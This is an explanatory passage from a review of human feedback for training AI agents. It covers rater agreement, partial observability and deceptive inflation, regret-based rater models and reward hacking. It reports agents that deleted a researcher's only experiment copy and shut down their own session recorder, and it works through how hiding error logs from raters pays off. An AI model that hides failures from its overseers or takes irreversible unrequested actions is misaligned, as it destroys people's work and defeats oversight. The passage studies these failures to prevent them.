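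The InstructGPT raters, who judged single answers from a language model, agreed 73% of the time, almost the same rate as the GDPval graders. This doesn't show that length doesn't reduce agreement, because the GDPval graders were specialists and had far more time. They also saw only the finished work, not the trajectory that led to it, so they avoided most of the reading but couldn't see anything that happened on the way.

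A single choice also reveals little about how bad the losing work was, because a comparison records every loss the same way. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5 had lost to a professional. The most common verdict was that the model's work was acceptable but weaker. In about 3% of verdicts, the experts called the model's work catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and in 23% they judged it better than the professional's.

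### Why people agree more on pass or fail

People tend to agree more often when they judge whether an agent succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), two to four graduate students reviewed video and step-by-step screenshots of each of 931 phone-agent runs and marked the run as a success or a failure. For three of their six computer agents, Hu and colleagues had a second person use a list of requirements to check whether 30% of the runs were fully completed.

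In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided computer tasks into subgoals and had people label which subgoal every step aimed at, whether that subgoal was feasible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. In *Aligning Agents via Planning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two people choose the better of two agent runs under written criteria.

| What people judged | Source | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
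|---|---|---|---|
| Which professional deliverable is better | Patwardhan and colleagues | 71% | – |
| Which agent run is better, by written criteria | Wang, Hu and colleagues | – | 0.71 to 0.86 |
| Whether a phone agent succeeded | Wang, Gu and colleagues | 88% | – |
| Whether a computer agent completed the whole task | Hu and colleagues | 89% to 99% | 0.77 to 0.88 |
| What a single step aimed at and achieved | Wang, Zhang and colleagues | – | 0.85 to 0.99 |

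Part of the gap arises because the 99% figure comes from OpenCUA-72B, an agent that completed only about 5% of its tasks. Two people who passed 5% of its runs at random would agree 90% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.86 for that agent. The phone runs are a fairer comparison, because 53% of them succeeded and guessing would give only about 50% agreement. If the students' errors were independent, 88% agreement means that each was right about 94% of the time, compared with 82% for the GDPval experts.

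Raters also have less to disagree about when the question is defined. For example, one agent might send an invoice to the right customer but format it badly, while another formats it well but sends it a day late. Two raters who know all this can still prefer different runs, because one cares more about appearance and the other about punctuality. If the question is whether the right customer received the invoice, they don't have to weigh appearance against punctuality. They also know which part of a long record to read, so they are less likely to miss the step that matters.

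The results for choices between two agent runs fit this explanation. Kappa was highest, at 0.86, for judging whether an agent had properly refused a harmful request, where the verdict depended on the worst unsafe episode. It was lowest, at 0.71, for complex planning, where raters had to weigh wasted steps against incomplete results. These figures probably overstate how well people judge long runs. Raters checked only 51 to 80 pairs of each kind, AI judges had already removed the ambiguous ones, and the benchmark's runs averaged about 11 turns.

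The labels on single steps show the same tendency. People agreed almost perfectly on which subgoal a step aimed at, but less on whether the subgoal was feasible (0.85) or whether the step made progress (0.87). An option can seem missing until someone opens the right submenu, and whether a step that adds both a feature and a bug counts as progress depends on the standard used.

Labelling this precisely took annotators between 5 and 20 hours per task, and the 305 tasks took more than 5,000 hours in all. The team first asked experienced reviewers to read an annotator's labels and comment on them. The reviewers were good at pointing out particular faults but struggled to give comprehensive feedback on such long records. The team then required them to label each run themselves before seeing the annotator's answers. A quick review of someone else's labels is therefore a weak check on a long trajectory,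 even when the reviewer is skilled.

High agreement on a defined question doesn't show that the definition covers what people care about. If the test is whether the invoice arrived, raters can all agree that an agent succeeded even though it deleted the customer's other files along the way.

### Damage in runs that were scored as solved

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer terminal work and biological data analysis, some of them 200 steps long. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, defined as a step that was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any solution. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was. For at least the biology runs, annotators also saw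 suggestions from an AI model. They were told to verify every step themselves, but a misleading suggestion could have led both to the same wrong answer.

The runs only partly resemble the worked example, where a single mistake decided the outcome. In 588 runs, 43% of all failures, nobody could identify one step that caused the failure. Those failures built up gradually, so a rater has to weigh many slightly poor decisions. In another 343 runs, the agent made a mistake but still solved the task. A rater who stopped reading at the first error would wrongly count these as failures.

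Mistakes also come in clusters, which helps raters who read only part of a run. In the software tasks, 3% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that followed a wrong one. In the terminal tasks, the figures were 5% and 58%. Rahman and colleagues counted 6,967 mistakes across both kinds of task. If a run contains seven wrong steps, a rater who reads a random fifth of it has a 79% chance of seeing at least one, compared with 20% if there is only one. However, those steps may be consequences of an earlier error, so the rater may see that something is wrong without finding the cause. Reading only the last step would miss most failures, because that step looked correct on its own in about 84% of the failed software and terminal runs.

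The most serious cases occurred in runs that the benchmark scored as solved. In one, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. This destroyed weeks of computation, and the agent then finished the project. In another, the agent shut down the process that was recording its session.

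Rahman and colleagues used AI judges to search all the runs for such actions. The main judge flagged 65 unsafe actions, none of which the task required, and classified 75% of them as irreversible. For 54% of these actions, the step had been labelled correct, and people had checked the labels. The annotators may still have been careful, because their definition of a mistake covered only steps that led away from a solution. Deleting somebody's experiment to free disk space leads towards a solution, so it would not count as a mistake.

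Two AI judges assessed the roughly 1,150 solved runs for irreversible damage. One found it in 3 runs (0.3%) and the other in 14 (1.2%), so the true number is uncertain. Such damage is rare on either count, but it is also where reading only part of a run fails most badly. A deletion can take a single step, so a rater who reads 40 of 200 steps has a one-in-five chance of seeing it, and even then it looks like sensible housekeeping. A rater who compares only the finished projects has no reason to prefer an agent that stopped to ask before deleting anything, and may mark it down for taking longer.

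## Judging trajectories that are only partly visible

In 2017, OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was meant to grasp an object but won raters' approval by moving between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The team solved the problem by drawing thick white lines in the scene to help raters judge depth.

The video did not show how far the hand was from the object, so more time or care would have helped these raters very little. Raters face a similar problem when they judge a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it drew on, or a coding agent's work without seeing every command it ran. They have to guess about what they can't see, and training then depends on those guesses.

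### How beliefs enter the comparison

Lang, Foote and colleagues worked out a theory of such cases in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, the rater sees only an observation of each trajectory, such as a video or a log. From this the rater forms a belief, meaning a probability for each trajectory that could have produced the observation, and then compares the returns to expect under that belief:

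P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(expected return of A − expected return of B))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with expected returns in place of actual ones. We can call the expected return the trajectory's apparent return.

Standard training software doesn't account for the human evaluators' limited view, so it treats apparent returns as true ones. With unlimited data, it recovers the apparent returns up to a constant, using the same calculation that would recover the true returns if the evaluators could see everything. Training then favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to them on average.

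An example with invented numbers illustrates what can go wrong with the robot hand. A real grasp has a return of 10, and anything else has a return of 0. A rater who sees the hand in front of the object is 80% sure that the hand is gripping it, so the apparent return is 8 whether or not the grip is real. A genuine attempt to grasp the object succeeds half the time and visibly knocks it away the other half.

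| Policy | Average true return | Average apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Try to grasp | 5 | 4 |
| Hover in front of the object | 0 | 8 |

Hovering looks twice as good as trying, although it achieves nothing.

Lang and colleagues describe such failures with four definitions:

- The overestimation error of a trajectory is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't.
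- The underestimation error is the amount by which the true return exceeds the apparent one, or zero if it doesn't.
- A policy shows deceptive inflation if, compared with the truly best policy, it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher average apparent return.
- A policy shows overjustification if, compared with the truly best policy, it has a lower average underestimation error and a lower average true return.

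Hovering has an overestimation error of 8. A real grasp has an underestimation error of 2 because the rater doubts it, so the policy of trying to grasp has an average underestimation error of 1. Hovering is therefore a case of deceptive inflation. The definition requires only that the rater's false beliefs help the agent score well, not that the agent intends anything.

Lang and colleagues illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who has a one-hour weekly meeting with a supervisor. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to plan. Spending the whole hour on the report leaves the supervisor better informed, but it is a worse use of the time. The formal definition is broader and also covers hovering, because a hand that never grasps anything gives the rater no real grasp to doubt.

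### Why one of the two failures must occur

The main theorem concerns deterministic observations, where each situation always looks the same to the rater, though different situations may look alike. If training favours a policy that is not truly the best, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof rests on an identity that holds for every policy:

average apparent return − average true return = average overestimation error − average underestimation error

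The favoured policy looks at least as good as the best policy but is actually worse, so its left-hand side is larger. Its right-hand side must therefore be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. In the example, both sides equal 8 for hovering and −1 for trying.

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as a condition on the size of the evaluator's errors. A worse policy can look best only if those errors favour it by at least as much as it loses in true return. Hovering meets this condition because it loses 5 in true return and gains 9 from the rater's errors.

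The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward network. It doesn't cover observations that vary at random, because the software then works from choice probabilities averaged over several observations and no longer recovers the apparent returns exactly. The theorem also doesn't imply that every overestimated policy is bad. Lang and colleagues construct cases in which the best policy looks better than it is and training still chooses it.

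### When hiding an error pays

Their main example is an agent that installs software while a rater reads the log. The agent first installs the drivers for an Nvidia graphics card, for a reward of 1. It can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on the card. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, so that the log still shows a success but not a failure. The rater dislikes hidden failures, so they reduce the reward by a further r.

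A log that mentions only the drivers has two explanations. The agent may have stopped there, for a return of 1, or it may have hidden a failure, for a return of 1 − 5 − r = −4 − r. If the rater gives the second explanation a probability of h, the apparent return is

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (−4 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r)

A failure that shows in the log has a return of −4. Hiding it pays whenever the short log looks better than that:

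1 − h(5 + r) > −4, which gives h < 5/(5 + r)

With r = 1, the agent benefits from hiding a failure unless the rater is more than 83% sure that a short log conceals one. This threshold falls to 50% with r = 5 and 20% with r = 20, so a rater who dislikes hidden errors more strongly can deter them with less suspicion.

Suppose that r = 1, that CUDA installs successfully half the time, and that the rater's suspicion is 50%:

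| After installing the drivers, the agent | Average true return | Average apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Hiding errors lowers the true return by 0.5 and raises the apparent return by 1, so training chooses it.

Greater suspicion doesn't always help. If CUDA has only a 10% chance of success, the agent should stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. Trying CUDA anyway and logging any errors returns −2.5 on average. But a rater with a suspicion of 90% values the short log at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4, so the logged attempt looks better. This leads to overjustification, where the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail because a visible failure shows the rater that it isn't hiding one.

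Ordinary training leads to the wrong choice in this case, however suspicious the rater is. An agent that tries CUDA with errors hidden either succeeds visibly or leaves exactly the same log as an agent that stopped. A rater who judges that log harshly penalises both agents, so trying still looks better than stopping.

### When needless logging pays

In the second example, the agent installs the programming language Python and can then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer reports only errors, so a successful installation produces no message. A verbose setting also reports success, but produces a long log that the rater would rather not read. If having Python alone has a value of 0, NumPy adds 5, a failed attempt subtracts 1, and the long log after a success subtracts r.

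The short log now means either that NumPy installed quietly or that the agent never tried. Let t be the rater's trust, the probability that the rater gives to a quiet success. With r = 1 and a 50% chance of success, the returns relative to having Python alone are:

| After installing Python, the agent | True return | Apparent return, t = 10% | Apparent return, t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
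| Installs NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Installs NumPy with the long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A rater whose trust is below 30% pushes the agent towards the long log, and a rater with more trust lets it skip the work. In general, for a success probability p, the threshold is (p(6 − r) − 1)/5.

Installing quietly is in fact the best policy, but training never favours it at any level of trust. An agent that stops is certain to get whatever value the rater places on the short log, while an agent that installs quietly risks a visible error.

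Lang and colleagues checked both thresholds by training on a simulated rater, varying the penalty r and the rater's beliefs. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicted. In the NumPy example, the agent's behaviour matched the prediction in all but four of the settings they tried. In those four, the agent used the long log although the theory predicted it would stop.

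A rater can't always avoid these failures by answering differently. Another of the paper's examples, recast here as a repair task, shows why. An agent can fake a repair that always looks real, or attempt a real one that occasionally fails visibly. Because fake and real repairs look the same, any rule for choosing between observations gives them the same learned reward. If that reward is higher than the reward for a visible failure, faking is the surest way to get it. If it is lower, the agent does best by failing visibly. Neither case leads to the honest repair, even if that is what the rater wants most.

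The incentive also applies to events the agent did not cause. In another example, the agent gives up some reward to hide that an episode began badly, or to reveal that it began well.

### Why a correct model of the rater may not be enough

In both installation examples, the software wrongly assumes that the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues proved that the true return can remain undetermined even with unlimited data and software that interprets each choice using a correct model of the rater's beliefs.

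In the CUDA example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Both outcomes have a true return of 11. Suppose the rater considers them equally likely. If the returns were instead 1 for an ordinary success and 21 for a success with errors suppressed, the rater would still expect 11 on seeing that log. The rater would make each choice with the same probability as before, so no number of comparisons could reveal which set of returns is the true one. But an agent trained on the second set would suppress errors every time.

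The general condition uses a table of beliefs, B, with a row for each observation and a column for each trajectory. Multiplying B by the list of returns gives the expected return for each observation. Two sets of returns therefore lead to identical choices if their difference D, apart from a constant, satisfies

B × D = 0

Because returns are sums of rewards for individual situations, D must also be such a sum. Lang and colleagues use the term "ambiguity" for the set of differences that meet both conditions.

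The second condition can remove the ambiguity altogether, as it does in the NumPy example. There, other trajectories with unmistakable logs reveal how much the rater values Python and how much it matters that the agent stops. The software can therefore work out the return of stopping after Python. It also knows the rater's trust, t, and the return that the rater expects from the short log, so only one unknown remains:

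return of quiet success = (expected return − (1 − t) × return of stopping)/t

Timing can also help. If two hidden situations look the same but usually last different lengths of time, a rater who knows this will judge long and short gaps differently, and that difference can reveal how much each situation is worth.

To test the idea, Lang and colleagues trained agents on the exact choice probabilities of a simulated rater, with r = 1, once in the ordinary way and once with the rater's beliefs built into the fitting. Each setting gave the same result in all ten training runs:

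| Task and chance of success | Rater's belief about the short log | Ordinary training | Training with beliefs modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% that it hides a failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Log errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% that it hides a failure | Try and log errors | Stop | Stop |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% that NumPy installed quietly | Stop | Install quietly | Install quietly |
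| NumPy, 50% | 10% that NumPy installed quietly | Use the long log | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Modelling the limited view produced the best policy in three of the four cases, while ordinary training never did. It failed in the remaining case because of the ambiguity in the CUDA example. The same ambiguity is present in the second row, where Lang and colleagues attribute the success to luck. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy successes.

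Modelling the rater's beliefs can lead to worse choices. Suppose options A and B look the same to the rater and are each worth 1, while C looks different and is worth 2. Ordinary training correctly chooses C. If the rater considers A and B equally likely, software that models this belief cannot rule out that A is worth 4 and B is worth −2, since their average is still 1. Unless other information rules this out, the software may choose A.

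Lang and colleagues proved that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs of the rater cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

### Describing beliefs by features

People don't assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a log. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore describe a rater's beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program contains a syntax error. A trajectory's true return is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the rater values it. The apparent return uses the same values but applies them to the features the rater believes are present. Software that accounted for the raters' belief that the robot hand was grasping could attribute their approval to grasping instead of hovering.

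In one of their examples, a rater scores four blocks of code and misses a security vulnerability in one of them. Because the rater notices no vulnerabilities, the scores contain no information about how much vulnerabilities matter. A learned reward that favours vulnerabilities would fit the scores perfectly.

The software can correct for a vulnerability the rater missed if the rater also scores a block with a vulnerability they notice. For example, suppose the rater gives 2 to the block with the missed vulnerability and −3 to an otherwise identical block whose vulnerability is obvious. The difference shows that a vulnerability lowers the score by 5, so the software can correct the first score from 2 to −3.

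This correction requires information about which features the rater cares about, which of them each trajectory really has, and which of them the rater believes it has. The second requirement is the most awkward, because correcting the score depends on detecting the vulnerability in the code, and developers who could do that reliably could simply show the result to the rater. Lang and Forré's main results also assume that raters can state apparent returns as numbers, though an appendix deals with choices.

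The approach would be more useful if an AI model's internal activity contained such information in a form people could not easily read. Lang and Forré propose building belief models from the internal representations of large AI models. They were encouraged by sparse autoencoders, which translate a model's internal activity into concepts people can interpret. The proposal is preliminary, and their work is theoretical.

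They also show that the software's features need not be the same as the rater's. It is enough for the software's model to reproduce every combination of true and apparent returns that the rater's real features allow, and to leave no ambiguity. This is difficult because a more flexible model can reproduce more combinations but may also leave more ambiguity.

A small example inspired by the robot hand shows how an extra assumption can help. A hand moves around a two-by-two grid and should press a button. The rater watches from one side and can see which column the hand and the button are in, but not which row. The software is programmed so that only pressing can earn a reward. If each arrangement can have its own reward, the software can add 1 for pressing in one arrangement and subtract 1 for pressing in its mirror image. The rater can't tell the two apart, so the changes cancel and the rater's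 answers can't rule them out. Assuming that the rater doesn't care about the scene's orientation removes this ambiguity.

Li and colleagues object that belief models of this kind need hand-specified beliefs, which don't transfer to open-ended work by language-model agents. They instead train a second AI model to search the whole trajectory for deception.

### What the theory leaves out

The CUDA example has seven situations and lasts three steps. It shows how a limited view can mislead training, but not how often this happens in systems with logs of thousands of lines. Researchers have separately measured misleading behaviour in trained language models, and those measurements are better evidence of how common the problem is.

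Lang and colleagues also assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment. This excludes agents that report on their own work, such as one that manages someone's savings and assures them that the savings are growing. Such reports can change a rater's beliefs directly, so the theory probably understates the problem for agents that write their own summaries. *RLHS* (2025) notes that the theory also ignores the interaction's later effects on the user's behaviour and well-being.

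A limited view does no harm in the ideal case where raters know the agent's policy and the environment completely and reason perfectly, because average apparent returns then equal average true returns. In the CUDA example with a 50% chance of success, suppose the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides errors. A rater who knows this treats a short log as a certain failure, worth −5. The policy's average apparent return is then 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, which is its true value. Logging errors looks better, at 3.5. If the agent instead always stops after installing the drivers, a rater who knows this values the same short log at 1.

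Lang and colleagues call these conditions unrealistic. Raters who met them could judge a policy correctly without seeing anything, by working out its average return. In practice, the policy changes throughout training, and raters learn about the changes late, if at all. A rater who came to trust short logs when the agent was stopping after installing the drivers may still trust them after the agent starts hiding errors.

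## Whether raters judge results or decisions

Two raters can see everything, make no mistakes and still choose different segments, because "which is better?" has several meanings. One rater may count what the agent gained and lost during the segment. Another may judge how well it acted given its situation, or how good its prospects are at the end. Fitting a reward to the choices requires assuming one of these meanings, and a choice alone doesn't show which one the rater had in mind.

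Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, illustrate the difference between judging results and judging decisions with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car speeds towards the wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, a crash looks likely from the start, but the car escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip shows any damage, so a rater who judges only results has to choose the first, though most people would surely choose the second.

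### Three ways to score a segment

Let V(s) be the best return the agent can still expect from situation s. Let Q(s, a) be the return it can expect if it takes action a there and acts as well as possible afterwards. Then

partial return = Σ r(t)

regret = Σ (V(s) − Q(s, a))

Both sums run over the steps of the segment. Each term of the regret is the expected cost of one action compared with the best action available, so a segment made up entirely of best actions has a regret of zero. Knox and colleagues put regret into the Bradley–Terry formula in place of the return, with the order reversed because less regret is better:

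P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(regret of B − regret of A))

When actions have no random effects, the values in the middle of the segment cancel and the regret becomes

regret = V(start) − (partial return + V(end))

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, use only the part in brackets, which they call the bootstrapped return. In their version, V(end) is the future return the rater expects, whether or not that expectation is correct.

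Suppose a scrape costs 5 and a crash costs 100. The car that crashes started out safe, while the other could not have avoided the scrape:

| Criterion | Car about to crash | Car that scrapes the wall | Preferred car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | 0 | −5 | About to crash |
| Regret | 100 | 0 | Scrapes the wall |
| Bootstrapped return | −100 | −5 | Scrapes the wall |

Regret and bootstrapped return can rank behaviour differently when luck is involved. A lottery winner has a high partial return and good prospects, and therefore a high bootstrapped return. But buying the ticket was still a bad bet, so someone who kept their money instead ranks higher by regret.

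*SP3O* (2026) reports that most methods still assume partial return. It proposes a compromise that accounts for where a segment ends but assumes less knowledge of the environment than regret does. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same criticism to AI reasoning, where people judge an unfinished solution by imagining how it will continue.

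### What people did in the delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the formulas on a game in which a van crosses a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earns $50, and hitting a sheep costs $50. Each move costs $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick. A roadblock costs another $1, and a coin gives $1 back. The researchers taught people these payoffs, let them drive the van on practice maps, and then asked each person to compare 40 to 50 pairs of short segments. After removing those who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people. Everyone had learned the same payoffs, so the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment.

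They measured each formula's prediction error as the average cross-entropy loss per comparison. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69. Partial return lowered it to 0.62 and regret to 0.57. A loss of 0.62 is equivalent to giving people's actual choices a probability of 54% every time, and a loss of 0.57 is equivalent to about 57%. Regret is the better predictor, but neither formula predicts individual answers well. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because an answer of "same" adds at least 0.69 under either formula.

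People also considered what might happen next. Among pairs with the same gap in partial return, they tended to choose the van whose prospects had improved more. Marklund and Van Roy note that the learned rewards in the 2017 experiment also reflected rewards the agent had not yet received, even though raters were told to judge only what the clips showed.

But nothing in the delivery game happens by chance, so regret there is just partial return combined with the change in prospects. The data show that people consider the future, but not whether they judge decisions or prospects. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues later separated the two in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) by adding tunnels that send the van to a random place. Ten people who simply said which path they preferred chose the van with the better change in expected return 67.8% of the time and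 the van with less regret 65.9% of the time, a difference too small to settle the question.

### What comparisons of results cannot reveal

If raters judge only results and never make a mistake, their answers don't show whether a gamble is worth taking, as in the thermostat example. Knox and colleagues prove that this can leave the best policy unknown. In their example, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble with even odds of winning a prize or losing 10:

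| Prize | Average result of the gamble | Raters' ranking of results | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −0.5 | Win, safe, lose | Safe |
| 11 | +0.5 | Win, safe, lose | Gamble |

The rankings are identical, but raters who judge by regret give different answers in the two cases. They prefer the gamble when the prize is 11, even if it loses, and the safe action when the prize is 9, even if the gamble wins. More generally, the segments these raters rank highest contain only optimal actions, so a complete set of comparisons is enough to identify the best policies.

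Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters' random mistakes would reveal the sizes of the gaps, but only with many answers. With β = 0.1, raters prefer winning to the safe result 71% of the time if the prize is 9 and 75% if it is 11. If the loss is 10, they prefer the safe result to losing 73% of the time. To learn that a prize of 9 is smaller than the loss, the software has to distinguish 71% from 73%, which takes about 5,400 answers for 95% reliability.

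Short segments leave a similar gap even when chance plays no part. Suppose a direct road takes 2 hours and a detour consists of two equal stretches. Raters who compare single steps will prefer one stretch of the detour to the direct road whether that stretch takes 0.5 or 1.5 hours. But the whole detour takes 1 hour in the first case and 3 in the second, so it is better than the direct road only in the first.

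Even if raters make random errors, comparing equally long segments by partial return still cannot reveal whether a constant has been added to the reward at every step. Adding a constant c raises the partial return of a three-step segment by 3c. If both segments have three steps, the increase cancels and every choice probability stays the same. The constant can nevertheless change how the agent behaves. An agent that loses 1 per step until it reaches its goal will hurry, but if 2 is added to every step, it gains 1 per step and does best by never finishing. Raters who compare segments by regret can distinguish these rewards, because the added constant changes which actions are best.

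One remedy is to include segments in which the agent finishes early. If one segment ends after one step and the other continues for three, the constant adds c to the first and 3c to the second, so it no longer cancels. Knox and colleagues collected a second batch of comparisons in the delivery game solely to help the partial-return formula in this way. Without that batch, the formula produced policies that performed worse than driving at random.

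With the extra comparisons, both formulas produced near-optimal policies every time the software learned from at least about 180 answers, though the average return was almost always higher with regret. With between 18 and 90 answers, regret produced near-optimal policies more often than partial return did. The case for regret is therefore strongest when answers are scarce or when nobody has chosen the pairs to suit partial return.

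Comparing complete trajectories removes much of the disagreement between judging results and judging decisions. If two runs start in the same situation, both reach an end and involve no chance, the one with the higher return also has less regret. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, ask for comparisons of whole trajectories to reduce problems with the assumed preference model. But for an agent that works for hours, comparing whole trajectories brings back the problems of judging long records.

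### What regret asks of raters

In the gambling example, regret identifies the best action only because the rater has worked out whether the gamble is worth taking. The formula assumes that raters recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less likely where people lack expertise. They designed the delivery game so that bad driving was easy to spot and the best route was hard to find, but their raters had learned every payoff and practised on the map. Someone reviewing a coding agent's choice of database may not know what the best choice was. Waiting until the consequences are known would help, but the ratings would then partly reflect luck.

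A rater's mistaken beliefs about the environment can also lead the software to infer the wrong goal. Marklund and Van Roy describe a rater who wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly. The rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure, and so prefers a step to the left. If the software models the grid correctly, and models the rater as knowing that it doesn't wrap around, it will infer that something on the left is valuable.

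They solve this by learning two functions at once, the reward and the future return that the rater expects from each situation. The rater's mistaken hope about the left edge then goes into the expected return and leaves the reward unchanged. They prove that if a rater's choices follow consistent beliefs about the future, the recovered reward ranks policies correctly even when those beliefs are wrong. This extends the modelling of raters' beliefs from what they think has happened to what they think will happen. But the beliefs must stay consistent across comparisons, which may not be true of a group of raters who are still learning about an agent.

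Regret is also harder to compute. Each time the learned reward changes, the software has to re-estimate how well the agent could do from every situation. Knox and colleagues used an approximation that works in a small grid and left extending it to complex tasks for future work.

### When software mistakes regret for reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the standard method works even if people judge by regret while most software assumes they judge by partial return. When this mismatch occurs, the software learns a score for each action that is roughly the negative of its regret, which researchers call the advantage. The best action in any situation scores 0 and every other action scores less.

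Using the exact advantage as a reward leaves the best policies unchanged, because an agent that always takes the best action collects 0 at every step and any other behaviour collects less. Training can even become faster, because the agent finds out immediately whether an action was good instead of waiting for its consequences.

The learned advantage is only approximate, however, and comparisons of equally long segments can't detect an error that is the same at every step. Suppose an agent loses 1 per step until it reaches its goal. Stepping away from the goal has an advantage of −2, because the agent wastes that step and the one it takes to return. Stepping back has an advantage of 0, so a round trip totals −2. If every estimate is too high by 0.5, the round trip totals −1 and the agent still heads for the goal. If every estimate is too high by 1.5, the round trip totals +1 and the agent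 can go back and forth forever.

Knox and colleagues tested this explanation in 1,080 simulated runs. They compared agents that used the learned advantage as a reward with agents that took the highest-scoring action in each situation, a choice that a constant error cannot affect. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, whether the agent could gain by going round in a loop correctly predicted which method did better.

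Adding steps with a reward fixed at 0 after the end of a task reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Knox and colleagues warn against treating partial return as a safe assumption, because the learned score often gives agents an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid finishing the task. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) uses contrastive preference learning, which fits a policy directly to raters' choices without first learning a score.

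For chatbots trained on single answers, the distinction matters little, because looking for the highest-scoring answer is correct whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The problem returns when an agent adds up scores over a long conversation or task.

Mistaking good prospects for reward is more dangerous. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that must cross a stepping stone to reach a goal. Suppose the goal is worth 100, standing on the stone loses 1 per step, and after each success the agent waits about 100 steps before trying again. If the learned reward gives the stone a value of 5 because it leads to the goal, staying there earns 5 per step. Going on to the goal earns only about 1 per step on average because of the wait. The agent therefore stays on the stone and actually loses 1 per step.

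They prove that the standard fitting method can produce such a reward when raters compare single steps by where they lead. The advantage avoids this problem because it measures changes in prospects. The agent gains reward by moving to a better position and loses it by moving back, so going in circles adds nothing overall. A reward for being in a good position, by contrast, accumulates at every step the agent stays there.

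This resembles a failure in the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. Marklund and colleagues report that an agent trained on a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

### Training raters to apply one criterion

Instead of changing the formula to fit people, developers can try to change how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this with both criteria. They displayed each segment's partial return or regret next to it, trained raters to work out one of these quantities, or changed only the wording of the question. They also tested whether the training carried over to a new game with a spaceship and different payoffs. The table shows how often people's choices matched the intended criterion:

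| Method | Criterion | Control group | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Changing the question | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |

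In every control group, people's choices matched regret more often than partial return. Training had a larger effect on partial return, partly because people's choices were further from it to begin with. Partial return was also easier to calculate, since people only had to add up the score so far, while for regret they had to estimate the best final score still possible from the end of each segment. In the new game, raters trained on regret found it harder to concentrate than those trained on partial return, and the researchers suspect that fatigue cancelled the benefit of the training.

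Changing the question takes much less effort than training raters. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved their answers towards partial return, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not move them towards regret. Raters may already have been judging decision-making when asked which path they preferred.

Raters can follow a rule they don't fully agree with. On a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), those trained on partial return rated their agreement with that rule at 4.2 on average, while those trained on regret rated their agreement with theirs at 6.3. Teaching people to count the score so far may make their answers fit the formula but leave out what they know about where a segment is heading.

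A better match with the formula did not guarantee a better reward either. In the original game, answers from raters trained on partial return often led to poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the unknown constant, because they chose segments mostly at random and few segments ended early. Answers from raters trained on regret produced near-optimal policies more often than the control group's answers did.

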